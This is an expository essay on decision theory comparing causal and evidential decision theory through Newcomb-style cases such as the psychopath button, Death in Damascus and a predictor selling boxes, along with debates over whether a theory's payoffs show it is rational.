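The smoking lesion helped convert Egan to CDT, and he still thinks EDT gets that case wrong. But he argues that CDT's formula fails to capture the advice it was meant to capture, "do what you expect will bring about the best results", because it holds the agent's initial view of the causal facts fixed. This does no harm in the smoking lesion, where smoking is evidence of a cancer that it does not cause. In Paul's case, however, pressing the button is evidence that pressing it would have bad results, which a causal decision theorist ought to care about.

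Egan finds the same flaw in a time travel case. Someone with a time machine wants to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. She could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. She is well equipped and has capable helpers, so before she decides, she may be confident that an attempt to prevent the fire would succeed. But she knows that the fire happened, so she knows that any attempt she actually makes will fail. Naive CDT can still recommend trying to prevent the fire.

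### An appointment in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper had already described an unstable decision, adapted from an old story, in their 1978 paper defending CDT. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that the appointment was always in Aleppo. To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from very reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city the book names and survives if he isn't.

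Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let the book be right nine times in ten. Suppose the man has a credence of 0.8 that he will stay in Damascus. His credence that the book says Damascus is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so going to Aleppo is worth 74 and staying is worth 26. He decides to go. Once he is 0.8 confident that he will go, the two values swap and staying looks better, so each change of mind gives him a reason to reverse it.

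Paul's decision is also unstable, though less obviously. If he becomes sure that he won't press the button, he becomes nearly sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is then worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. Egan argues that pressing is irrational because, when there are two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. But if Paul abstains, he can confidently expect that pressing would have been better, so abstaining is irrational by the same standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Ahmed, that Egan's analysis makes every option irrational when extended to certain other problems. It would make both staying and leaving irrational for the man in Damascus.

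Abstaining still seems much better than pressing, probably because someone who presses expects to have lost 89, while someone who abstains expects to have missed out on only 7.8.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

Paul's trouble depends on his starting credences, and he would be fine if he had begun with a higher credence that he is a psychopath. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, found a case where the starting credences don't matter. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think that her prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The buyer cares only about money and has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee. His profit is:

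| | She predicted the first box | She predicted the second box | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy the second box | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let his credences in the three predictions be p₁, p₂ and p₀, which add up to 1. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so his credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box, it is p₀ + p₁. Adding these gives

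(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be below one half, so he must think that at least one of the boxes is at least 50 per cent likely to hold $3. By the causal formula, that box is worth $1.50 or more and costs $1. He should therefore buy it, and he expects to gain at least 50 cents.

But whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong about him, and she is wrong a quarter of the time. On average he gets

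0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The evidential formula uses 75 cents as the value of the box, so EDT recommends buying nothing. As soon as the buyer has paid, he also has to admit that his box is probably empty and worth only that much.

The seller's predictions needn't be very accurate. Suppose she is right about which box he will buy only 55 per cent of the time, and puts $2.10 in the box she predicts he won't buy. He then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys holds 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

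They also describe a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself to turn the boxes down, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy one. On Monday he evaluates that purchase as he would anyone else's, and sees an expected loss of 25 cents. So he pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. An evidentialist would also pay on Monday if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem is the purchase, not the reasoning about whether to cancel.

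Philosophers disagree about whether schemes for extracting money can refute a theory of rationality. Even so, the buyer's position is odd, because his theory recommends buying a box when he is free to walk away and can foresee that he will regret buying either one.

### Choosing only what you could stand by

The oldest repair comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose own theory was evidential. He proposed that a rational person should make decisions she would still endorse after making them. To test an option, she supposes that she has finally decided on it, then compares it with the alternatives using the credences she would have at that point. If no alternative does better, the option is ratifiable. Paul Weirich and William Harper later gave versions of the test that use the causal formula for the comparison, which makes them the relevant versions for repairing CDT.

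Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable. If he had decided to press, pressing would be worth −89 and abstaining 0. If he had decided to abstain, pressing would be worth 7.8 more than abstaining. In the Damascus case, deciding on either city makes the other look safer. In the box seller case, deciding to buy either box makes it likely that the other is full, and deciding to buy nothing makes it likely that both are full. If a rational agent may choose only ratifiable options, nobody in these cases has a rational option.

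The usual answer is to let them toss a coin. If Death can't predict how it will land, the man's decision to toss it gives him no evidence about which city is in the book. He can then stand by that decision, since he has no reason to prefer either city to the toss. But this helps only if they have such a coin and nobody penalises them for using it. Weirich imagined that Death would hunt down anyone who tried to randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise imagine that the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will let chance decide. If he then decides to randomise, he would rather not buy at all, so once again no option is ratifiable.

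A ratifiable option can still look like a bad choice. In an example from Anil Gupta, someone can smoke a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. People inclined towards cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, and vice versa, but both groups would be much worse off not smoking. People inclined not to smoke are slightly better off as they are. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option. But someone with a strong urge to smoke has every reason to think that not smoking would be terrible for her. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, says that it would be crazy for her to refrain just because that is the only choice she could ratify.

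A gentler version of the idea measures how badly each option fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits it to David Barnett and to a 2020 paper by Gallow. With two options, A's score is the utility of A minus the utility of B, both calculated on the supposition that the agent does A. Pressing scores −89 and abstaining scores −7.8, so Paul should abstain. This verdict matches what most people think, and the method always gives an answer. Jack Spencer objects that it sometimes forbids an option the agent is going to take, even though that option has better prospects than any other, given the information that taking it provides.

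Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, proposes a new theory designed to agree with Egan about these cases while staying as close as possible to CDT. He and Ahmed both think deliberation ought to end with a particular option, which the other main repair of CDT often doesn't provide.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, thinks the psychopath button case highlights an easily overlooked link between rational choice and rational credence. Deliberational CDT uses this link. Its supporters keep the causal formula but object to the credences Egan puts into it.

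Joyce's main example is the murder lesion. He thinks that if Mary shoots based on her initial credences, she is like a blackjack player who has a seven showing and hasn't looked at her other card. The player can calculate that she probably has less than 17 and should ask for another card. Her calculation is correct, but it would be daft to act on it when she could turn the card over. Joyce concludes that people should act on their expected utilities only after taking in all the free evidence about what their acts would cause. Paul also has free evidence that he hasn't used. He has just discovered that pressing looks like his best option, which makes it more likely that he will press and therefore that he is a psychopath.

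In 1990 the philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out a model of how this kind of thinking could go. The agent calculates the utility of each act from her current credences. She then becomes more confident that she will do the acts that look better than average, and less confident that she will do the others. This changes her credences about the states, so she calculates the utilities again, and she goes on until nothing changes. One of the rules that Skyrms considered is

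new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / average U

Here P(A) is her credence that she will do A. The average weights each act's utility by her credence that she will do it, and the utilities need a scale on which the worst outcome is 0. For Paul, that means adding 100 to everything, so pressing starts at 104.5 and abstaining at 100. After one round, his credence that he will press rises from 0.0341 to 0.0356. His credence that he is a psychopath goes from 0.05 to 0.0513, and on the original scale pressing falls from 4.5 to 4.36. More rounds push it down further. It reaches 0 when

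10 × (1 − q) − 100q = 0

where q is his credence that he is a psychopath. That gives q = 1/11, or about 0.09, and by then he thinks he has about an 8 per cent chance of pressing. Since pressing and abstaining are now worth the same, he has no reason to change his mind any further. In Damascus, the man settles at even odds for each city.

Supporters of this approach disagree about what to do next. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) wants a theory that respects what he calls Piaf's maxim, that a rational person can't foresee regretting her decisions. He requires a rational agent to be at the resting point already, and treats her credences about her own acts as a kind of mixed decision. Paul would choose to press with a probability of 0.08, and he wouldn't foresee regretting that mixture.

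Joyce thinks that foreseen regret isn't always a reason against an act. If an expert warns you that you will bitterly regret eating a very hot pepper, you learn something about the pepper that makes eating it look worse. Paul, however, has already taken the possible regrets into account when he reaches his resting point. He knows that he will wish he had done otherwise whatever he does, but he doesn't know whether the wish will be justified. It will be if he presses and is a psychopath, or if he abstains and isn't one. He thinks the probability that he is a psychopath is 1/11, and pressing if he is one would be ten times as bad a mistake as abstaining if he isn't, so the two options look equally good to him. On Joyce's view he may press, abstain or toss a coin.

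Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks even this adds too much to CDT. In Armendt's view, the theory has always recommended the act that is best by the agent's *current* credences, so Egan is applying advice based on earlier credences to a decision made with later ones. If Paul runs out of time halfway through deliberating, he should do whatever looks best at that moment. Thinking takes effort, and the resting point of a complicated problem would be hard to calculate. Armendt advises anyone who recognises a decision of this kind to just pick.

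### What the repair costs

The obvious objection is that this allows Paul to press the button. Joyce accepts the corresponding result in the murder lesion case, that Mary may shoot, and distrusts the intuition against it. Psychologists have found that people make many persistent errors when judging choices, including favoring whatever looks like the status quo too strongly. Joyce also changes the murder lesion case so that doing nothing is no longer comfortable. In the new version, a tyrant is on his way to murder ten people, and you could shoot him. One in three of those who shoot don't have the lesion and hit their target. If you miss, life in your country will become terrible. Some people are less happy to let the ten die in this version.

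This does weaken the intuition about the murder lesion, but it is harder to believe that everyone is mistaken about the button. Joyce doesn't think stronger evidence would help either. Even if 99.9 per cent of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1 per cent of the others do, he thinks an agent who has thought it through will still be indifferent, because people who don't shoot almost always pass up a perfect opportunity.

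A second version of Death in Damascus makes the drawback easier to see. Reed Richter pointed out in the 1980s that the two cities needn't be equally attractive, so suppose that the camel to Aleppo costs 10. The man's deliberation now settles when he is 0.55 confident that the book lists Damascus, because staying is then worth 45 and going is worth 55 − 10 = 45. According to Joyce, he may buy the camel. But nine out of ten people will die whether they flee or stay, so the camel seems to be a waste of money. A causal decision theorist can reply that this comparison is just evidential reasoning, and that leaving might save this man. That is the two-boxer's usual answer, and anyone who rejects it in Newcomb's problem will reject it here.

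The problem gets worse for CDT if the man can pay 1 to let a coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the coin. Whatever he believes about the book, at least one of the two cities is worth 50 or more to him, while the coin is worth only 49, so CDT never recommends paying for it, with or without deliberation. Yet he has a one in ten chance of surviving if he picks a city himself, and an even chance if he uses the coin. Ahmed used a case like this against Joyce's version of the theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, take it to show that causal decision theorists have too narrow an idea of what depends on an agent's choice, and offer functional decision theory instead.

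Deliberation doesn't protect the buyer of the boxes either. The proof that one of them is worth at least $1.50 works for any credences, including those he ends up with. If he settles at even odds between the boxes and is sure that the seller expected him to buy one of them, each box is worth exactly $1.50, so the theory lets him pick either. But if he always breaks ties by taking the first box, a seller who knows this can keep that box empty.

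Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a repair that would keep him from losing money. He could consider several sets of credences instead of one, including a set on which the first box is probably empty and a set on which the second is. If he judged each purchase by the credences that are worst for it, he would buy neither box, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he would no longer be calculating expected utility in the ordinary way.

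### Why the repaired theory still takes both boxes

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem starts with a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box contains the million. The expected value of taking one box is then $500,000 and that of taking both is $501,000, so she begins to lean towards taking both. A deliberational theorist wants her to treat this inclination as evidence and update on it. Her credence in the million falls, reaching 0.1 once she is certain that she will take both. The expected values are now $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Updating has lowered each by $400,000 and left the difference between them at $1,000.

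Ratifiability gives the same result. If she had decided on one box, she would be 0.9 confident that it was full. Taking both would then be worth $901,000 and taking one $900,000, so she couldn't stand by her decision. If she had decided on both, taking both would still be worth $1,000 more. On the scale Gallow and Barnett proposed, two-boxing scores +1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000.

Joyce thinks naive CDT became the standard version because causal decision theorists developed their view in response to Newcomb's problem. It makes no difference there which credences they use, so they got into the habit of writing as if only the initial ones mattered. Someone who knew no other cases could easily think CDT forbids agents to learn from their own inclinations. Joyce holds that agents should learn everything they can about what their acts would cause, and that EDT goes wrong only by also counting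 what acts indicate about things nobody can change.

A one-boxer can accept all of this about Paul and still have no new reason to take both boxes. However much the deliberational agent learns from her inclinations, she still uses the same credence in the million for both acts. This assumes that causal independence is enough to justify using the same credence, and the repairs provide no new argument for that assumption.

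Some philosophers have tried to end the dispute by having evidentialists deliberate too, in the spirit of the tickle defence. Simon Huttegger has developed a deliberative theory in which the evidential and causal recommendations agree, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer think the available solutions to unstable decisions are hard to combine with two-boxing. If they are right, a causal decision theorist may have to choose between a good answer for Paul and the usual answer to Newcomb's problem.

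In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against CDT, and that anyone not already persuaded by Newcomb's problem shouldn't be persuaded by them. That seems right about the psychopath button, at least if Paul can deliberate before choosing. It is less clearly right about the case where boxes cost a dollar each. A two-boxer who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can say that the million was never available to her, but someone who buys a box could have kept his dollar by not buying.

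## Whether results can show which theory is better

The buyer of the dollar boxes can complain that following his decision theory costs him money. One-boxers think two-boxers should have the same complaint, about much larger sums. Lewis, a two-boxer, reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Behind the taunt is an argument with three premises:

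1. People who take one box leave richer, on average, than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this in advance, including the people choosing.
3. A theory of rational choice is about means to ends, so we should judge it by the ends its followers secure.

If all three are true, CDT gives bad advice in Newcomb's problem. *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price, 2011) calls this challenge the best-known argument for EDT.

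With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so the first two premises hold. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the third premise can't simply mean that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return. An act's expected return, calculated this way, is its evidential expected value, so the premise would just restate EDT. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is that they choose more rationally.

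### Riches for the irrational

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. When they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had similarly concluded in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the money is in place before anyone acts.

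Two-boxers shouldn't take too much comfort from this. As Greene (2018) notes in *Success-First Decision Theories*, the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality, and would do the same if every philosopher thought one-boxing was rational. Greene doesn't accuse Lewis or Gibbard and Harper of overlooking this, but thinks two-boxers should admit that rational people end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

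Lewis had hoped that one-boxers could also accept his moral that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined that the predictor announces it will now leave the million only for people it expects to do whatever EDT counts as irrational.

No predictor could carry out this policy, because every possible case leads to a contradiction. According to EDT, an agent should take one box if the gap between her credence in the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing is more than 0.001. If the gap is smaller, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers, which makes the gap nearly 1. If the gap is larger, two-boxing is irrational, so the million goes to two-boxers and one-boxing becomes evidence that the box is empty, making the gap negative. If the gap is exactly 0.001, neither act is irrational,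 so the predictor never leaves a million and the gap is about 0.

For an evidentialist, a choice is rational if she expects it to come with a million. So she can never be sure, as she chooses, that the irrational act will come with riches and the rational one won't. Lewis regretfully called the argument a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

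### The same choice or the same chances

Evidentialists face a version of the taunt when both boxes are transparent. EDT then recommends taking both, as CDT does, but the people who get rich are those who would leave a visible $1,000 behind. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this point in a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica answers that she and the people who saw a million faced different choices, because they had different evidence. She thinks riches are a sign of rationality only among people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

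Schwarz also thinks such comparisons matter only if everyone faces the same choice. He imagines hosting a dinner where decision theorists who have endorsed CDT order from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that is obviously not evidence for either theory.

Two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is like a dinner of this kind. Wells argues for this with a case called Bluecomb, where an observer looks at each player and puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes a million. Green, who doesn't, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is far richer, but only because of eye color, and has given up $1,000 every month. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might similarly rely on a brain scan and predict one-boxing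 for anyone whose brain has a certain property. One-boxers tend to have the property, so they tend to find a million in the box. Wells concludes that they are rich for the same reason as Blue.

The comparison helps two-boxers, but it is imperfect because eye colour has nothing to do with how anyone reasons, whereas the scanned property might be the tendency to find the case for one-boxing convincing. Counting that tendency as luck is a bit odd. Wells treats the property as part of the agent's circumstances because the agent can't control it by the time she chooses. That is true, but a one-boxer doesn't accept that only what she can still control matters.

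In Gallow's dialogue, Erica proposes imagining the same choice many times over, so that luck evens out. Chloe agrees, but asks which series of rounds they should imagine, and this is where the two sides disagree. Someone who always takes one box can expect to find the million in 90 per cent of her rounds, compared with 10 per cent for someone who always takes both.

| | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
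|---|---|---|
| Rounds that a one-boxer can expect | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Rounds that a two-boxer can expect | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 in the first row with the $101,000 in the second, because those are the amounts the two of them would really make. Chloe compares figures within a row, because both players have the same opportunities only in that case. Nothing in the table favours one comparison over the other.

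Chloe's comparison has its own difficulty in a game where a predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to open, and is right 80 per cent of the time. A player who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in those same rounds. The reverse is true for a player who always opens the white door, so both choices fail Chloe's test. The game has the same structure as the Damascus problem, with money instead of Death. Gallow has Chloe revise her proposal until she holds that rational people are good at creating wealth over the long run, which isn't the same as ending up with more of it.

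### Turning the taunt around

If payoffs showed which theory was better, it would matter whether CDT ever earns the higher payoff. Arntzenius, who proposed Piaf's maxim, offered a case about baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells an agent whether she will win her bet. She must then bet either on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2.

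If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet means winning $2 and the Yankees bet means winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet means losing $1 and the Yankees bet means losing $2. By EDT she should therefore bet on the Red Sox every time, and on average she loses

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

A causal decision theorist with no opinion about which bet she will make learns nothing about the game from the predictor. She bets on the Yankees every time and gains 70 cents on average.

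Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius calculates the average over the wrong set of bets. Wells explains why the averages mislead. EDT recommends the Red Sox only after the predictor has spoken, so we should compare people who have heard the same thing. People who bet on the Red Sox make more than others who hear that they will win, and lose less than others who hear that they will lose.

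Two-boxers may find this reply familiar, since the dominance argument also compares people group by group. But the bettor knows which group she is in, while the person facing the boxes doesn't. This difference is crucial for an evidentialist, who holds that only people with the same evidence face the same choice. Schwarz still thinks the baseball case shows that the taunt proves too much.

Wells accepts the objection about averages and adds another. A causal decision theorist who hears that she will lose, and expects to bet on the Yankees, should conclude that the Red Sox will win. That gives her a reason to switch and then, by the same reasoning, a reason to switch back. She therefore can't count on the 70 cents, which depends on betting on the Yankees every time.

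Wells's own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, avoids these problems. A fair coin toss determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. No sensible person would buy it, but there is also a predictor, who has forecast her choice and controls a light. If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will buy it, the predictor turns the light off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide. The agent sees the light before she chooses, unless she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

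To keep the sums simple, suppose that the predictor is never wrong. The evidential values are:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 (certainly the cheque) | $2,667 (two chances in three of the cheque) |
| Light off | −$3,667 (one chance in three of the cheque) | −$4,000 (certainly the invoice) |

For the first entry, if she buys the box, the predictor must have forecast that she would. Given that forecast, the light is never on when the box holds the invoice, so if the light is on, she has the cheque. The cheque is worth $6,000, and the box cost her $3,000. The same reasoning gives the other entries.

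So under EDT she should pay $3,000 for a box she could have for free, whatever the light shows. She knows this before she looks, and she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she buys the box and to gain $1,000 if she takes it for free. If she pays to avoid seeing the light, she will take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average after the fee, which is better than losing $2,000, so she pays the fee. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

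Everyone who plays has an even chance of the cheque, so the evidentialist can't blame the difference on a rigged game. Wells says that a difference between two groups must be explained at least partly by something they don't share. So it doesn't help the evidentialist to say that she would do just as well if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free, because causal decision theorists can't bind themselves either and they still make money.

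Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two agents have different evidence when they decide about the fee, because one knows she will later follow EDT and the other knows she will follow CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that the same objection would undermine the original taunt. An evidentialist facing Newcomb's boxes expects to find the million and a causal decision theorist expects an empty box, so their credences differ too. This answer seems right, at least for people who know which theory they follow.

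Weatherson adds a game where the difference in evidence disappears. A chooser sees a fair coin land, then publicly picks Up or Down. A demon, who hasn't seen the coin but has predicted her strategy almost perfectly, tries to guess how it landed. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
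| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone picks Up. If it lands tails, an evidentialist reasons that picking Down would probably get her 44, because the demon will have foreseen her choice and worked out that the coin landed tails. If she picked Up on both heads and tails, her choice would reveal nothing about the coin, so the demon would guess at random and she would get (40 + 28)/2 = 34 on average. So she picks Down on tails. Because her choice then reveals how the coin landed, the demon also guesses correctly on heads, when she gets 40, and her overall average is 42.

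Under Gallow's version of CDT, which compares how badly each option does against its alternative, she picks Up on tails too. The demon always has to guess, and she averages (40 + 400)/2 = 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall. On tails, the two kinds of chooser have the same evidence. Both know that they would have picked Up on heads and that the demon knew it.

Weatherson doesn't take this to refute EDT. Evidentialists would do better if the 400 were less than 60, even though that payoff is possible only on heads and the two theories disagree only on tails. So which group ends up richer depends on a payoff that is irrelevant under both theories where they disagree. The comparison tests which theory it would have been best to adopt in the first place. That is a strange test for EDT and CDT, which both evaluate each choice by its own consequences. Weatherson leaves open whether it can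 be used for other theories.

### Testing theories as if they were drugs

Greene wants decision theorists to make this comparison. On this "success-first" approach, someone who invents decision theories is like an engineer, and someone who evaluates them is like a scientist testing a new medicine. The economist Thomas Schelling inspired the idea with simple coordination games. In one, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Real people mostly say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is rational, whatever its justification.

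The experiments are thought experiments, but they have the usual parts. The dependent variable is how well people do by the values in question, which Greene leaves others to settle. The independent variable is what the experimenter changes, and everything else that might affect the result has to stay the same. Greene names three controls:

- The agents' beliefs are accurate. If someone believes that a predictor is nearly always right, then in the experiment it is nearly always right.
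- The agents can think for as long as they need to.
- Nobody rewards or punishes a theory as such. A demon who kills everyone who follows CDT tells us nothing about CDT, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu medicine would tell us nothing about the medicine.

Greene thinks the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about the independent variable. If the experimenter varies the act and leaves the forecast alone, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they otherwise would have, even when the boxes are transparent. If the experimenter instead varies people's decision theory before the predictor examines them, people whose theory recommends one-boxing get about $1,000,000, and people whose theory recommends two-boxing get about $1,000. This also holds for transparent boxes, which is why Greene thinks EDT's success in the original problem doesn't vindicate it. An evidentialist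 could simply record what people choose and what they get, and measure the correlation between them, which is all she claims to measure.

In the smoking lesion, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects the lesion. Whichever one the experimenter varies, people who don't smoke miss out on a pleasure and get cancer just as often. Greene thinks this is a better reason to smoke than the bare intuition that one should. The approach also favours paying for the coin in the Damascus case, because people who use it survive more often.

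Greene thinks the experimenter should vary theories rather than acts because rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the more rational one to do predictably worse. Many people will find that attractive, but a two-boxer denies that the luck is the same, since one of the two already has a million in front of her when they choose.

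The third control doesn't settle this either. Greene holds that the predictor responds to predicted acts and not to theories, so Newcomb's problem is a fair test in a way that the murderous demon isn't. A two-boxer may accept this distinction but doubt that it matters, since in both cases people do badly because of something that happened before they chose, not because of what they then did.

This approach also limits when a theory can be credited with a result. The experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a theory, so if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory can't have influenced the forecast. Greene says such an experiment would test whatever produced the agent, not her decision theory. So even on this approach, whether one-boxing is the successful choice depends on what the predictor responds to.

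### Imposing a theory on everyone

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines an exact measure for comparing decision theories. Sjölander, who comes to the subject from causal inference, complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He scores theories from the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one, perhaps through education or regulation. A theory's score is the average utility that people would have if the policy-maker imposed it, written E(U(d)), where d is the theory.

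The model adds two variables to Pearl's causal diagrams, one for the theory an agent follows and one for her beliefs about the world. This lets Sjölander separate what the agent expects from what would really happen, which the usual formulas don't do.

Outside Newcomb's problem, causal reasoning does better on this measure. Sjölander proves that if the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through what they do, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and a new theory, personal decision theory, scores at least as well as any other. As Sjölander defines them, EDT and CDT use averages for the population, while an agent who follows personal decision theory estimates what each act would do for her in particular. If smoking would be good for 70 per cent of people and bad for the rest, everyone smokes under CDT, but only the 70 per cent smoke under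 personal decision theory. Many causal decision theorists would probably say that personal decision theory is just CDT for people who know more about themselves, and Sjölander suspects that some of them have meant CDT that way all along.

In Newcomb's problem, a theory can affect people's winnings without going through their acts, because the predictor may detect it. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Under theory d, the average winnings are

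E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing) + z × (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing))

Here both probabilities are what they would be if the policy-maker imposed d. Under CDT everyone takes both boxes, so the first probability is 1. Under EDT, with a good enough predictor, everyone takes one box and it is 0. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast. Subtracting EDT's score from CDT's gives

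x − zΔ

Following CDT always gains the small prize but loses the large one in a proportion Δ of cases. So it earns more on average only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

| Chance of a two-boxing forecast under EDT | Under CDT | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |

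What matters is whether the forecast would change if people changed their theory, and the predictor's past accuracy doesn't tell us that. If it relies on age and sex, imposing a theory makes no difference to the forecasts, and CDT wins by $1,000. If it relies on eye movements or brain activity, which a person's way of deciding might well affect, EDT can win easily. For Neal's statistical predictor, which used facts such as height and place of birth, Δ would be close to 0. (It also asked whether people had taken a philosophy course, which might be how the policy-maker spreads the theory.)

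A theory that left the choice partly to chance could do better than both. Suppose that people take both boxes with probability p, and that the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². Under the best theory, they then take both boxes one time in 2,000 and earn 25 cents more on average than people who always take one box.

The result depends on several assumptions. Each agent makes one choice between two acts. Agents don't affect one another, which excludes prisoner's dilemmas. Two theories that always recommend the same act must also lead to the same forecasts, so one theory's followers can't be harder to predict than the other's.

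CDT wins in the first row of the table partly because EDT's followers don't know about the policy. The assumption that their beliefs are correct means only that they know how one-boxers and two-boxers did on average in the population before the policy. Suppose one-boxers there averaged $900,000 because the predictor uses traits that go with one-boxing. If the policy-maker then makes everyone follow EDT without changing those traits, they all take one box, expecting $900,000, and get perhaps $500,000. An evidentialist who knew about the policy might see that her choice was no longer good evidence of her traits, and take both boxes.

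The measure is also an average over a population, which a legislator could sensibly care about. But someone standing in front of the boxes isn't choosing for a population, and she can't choose which theory the predictor found when it examined her.

### Whether winning can be the standard

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that no measure of performance can show by itself which decision theory is better. As AI safety researchers, they often hear that people can choose between CDT, EDT and their rivals by picking whichever gets the most utility. They think every way of making this precise has one of two faults. Either it counts a very wide range of beliefs and decisions as rational, or it sets a target that is unconnected to what we ultimately want unless we add substantial assumptions. In a dispute between decision theories, those assumptions tend to be the ones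 in dispute.

The first definition they consider is avoiding any strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another. Nobody objects to this, but it leaves most questions open. Someone who satisfies it behaves as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of credences, which could be almost anything. It doesn't help with Newcomb's problem either, because each side can accuse the other of choosing a sure loss. If the predictor is infallible, a two-boxer is certain to get less than one-boxers do, and a one-boxer is certain to get less than she would have got by taking both boxes.

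A second definition is doing as well as possible in the long run, by trying different strategies and keeping those that work. This requires feedback and unlimited chances to try again, which people don't have when a mistake is permanent. Even with plenty of feedback, someone has to decide how to credit a result to a choice, as the researchers did when they trained a language model against its copies.

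People also defend a rule by its past success. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that a good record is a reason to trust a rule only if whatever made it work before still applies. Gut feeling may be a good guide to people but not to the stock market, and we need beliefs about how each works to know this. One-boxers have an excellent record, but the two sides disagree about whether taking one box can still bring about what made them rich.

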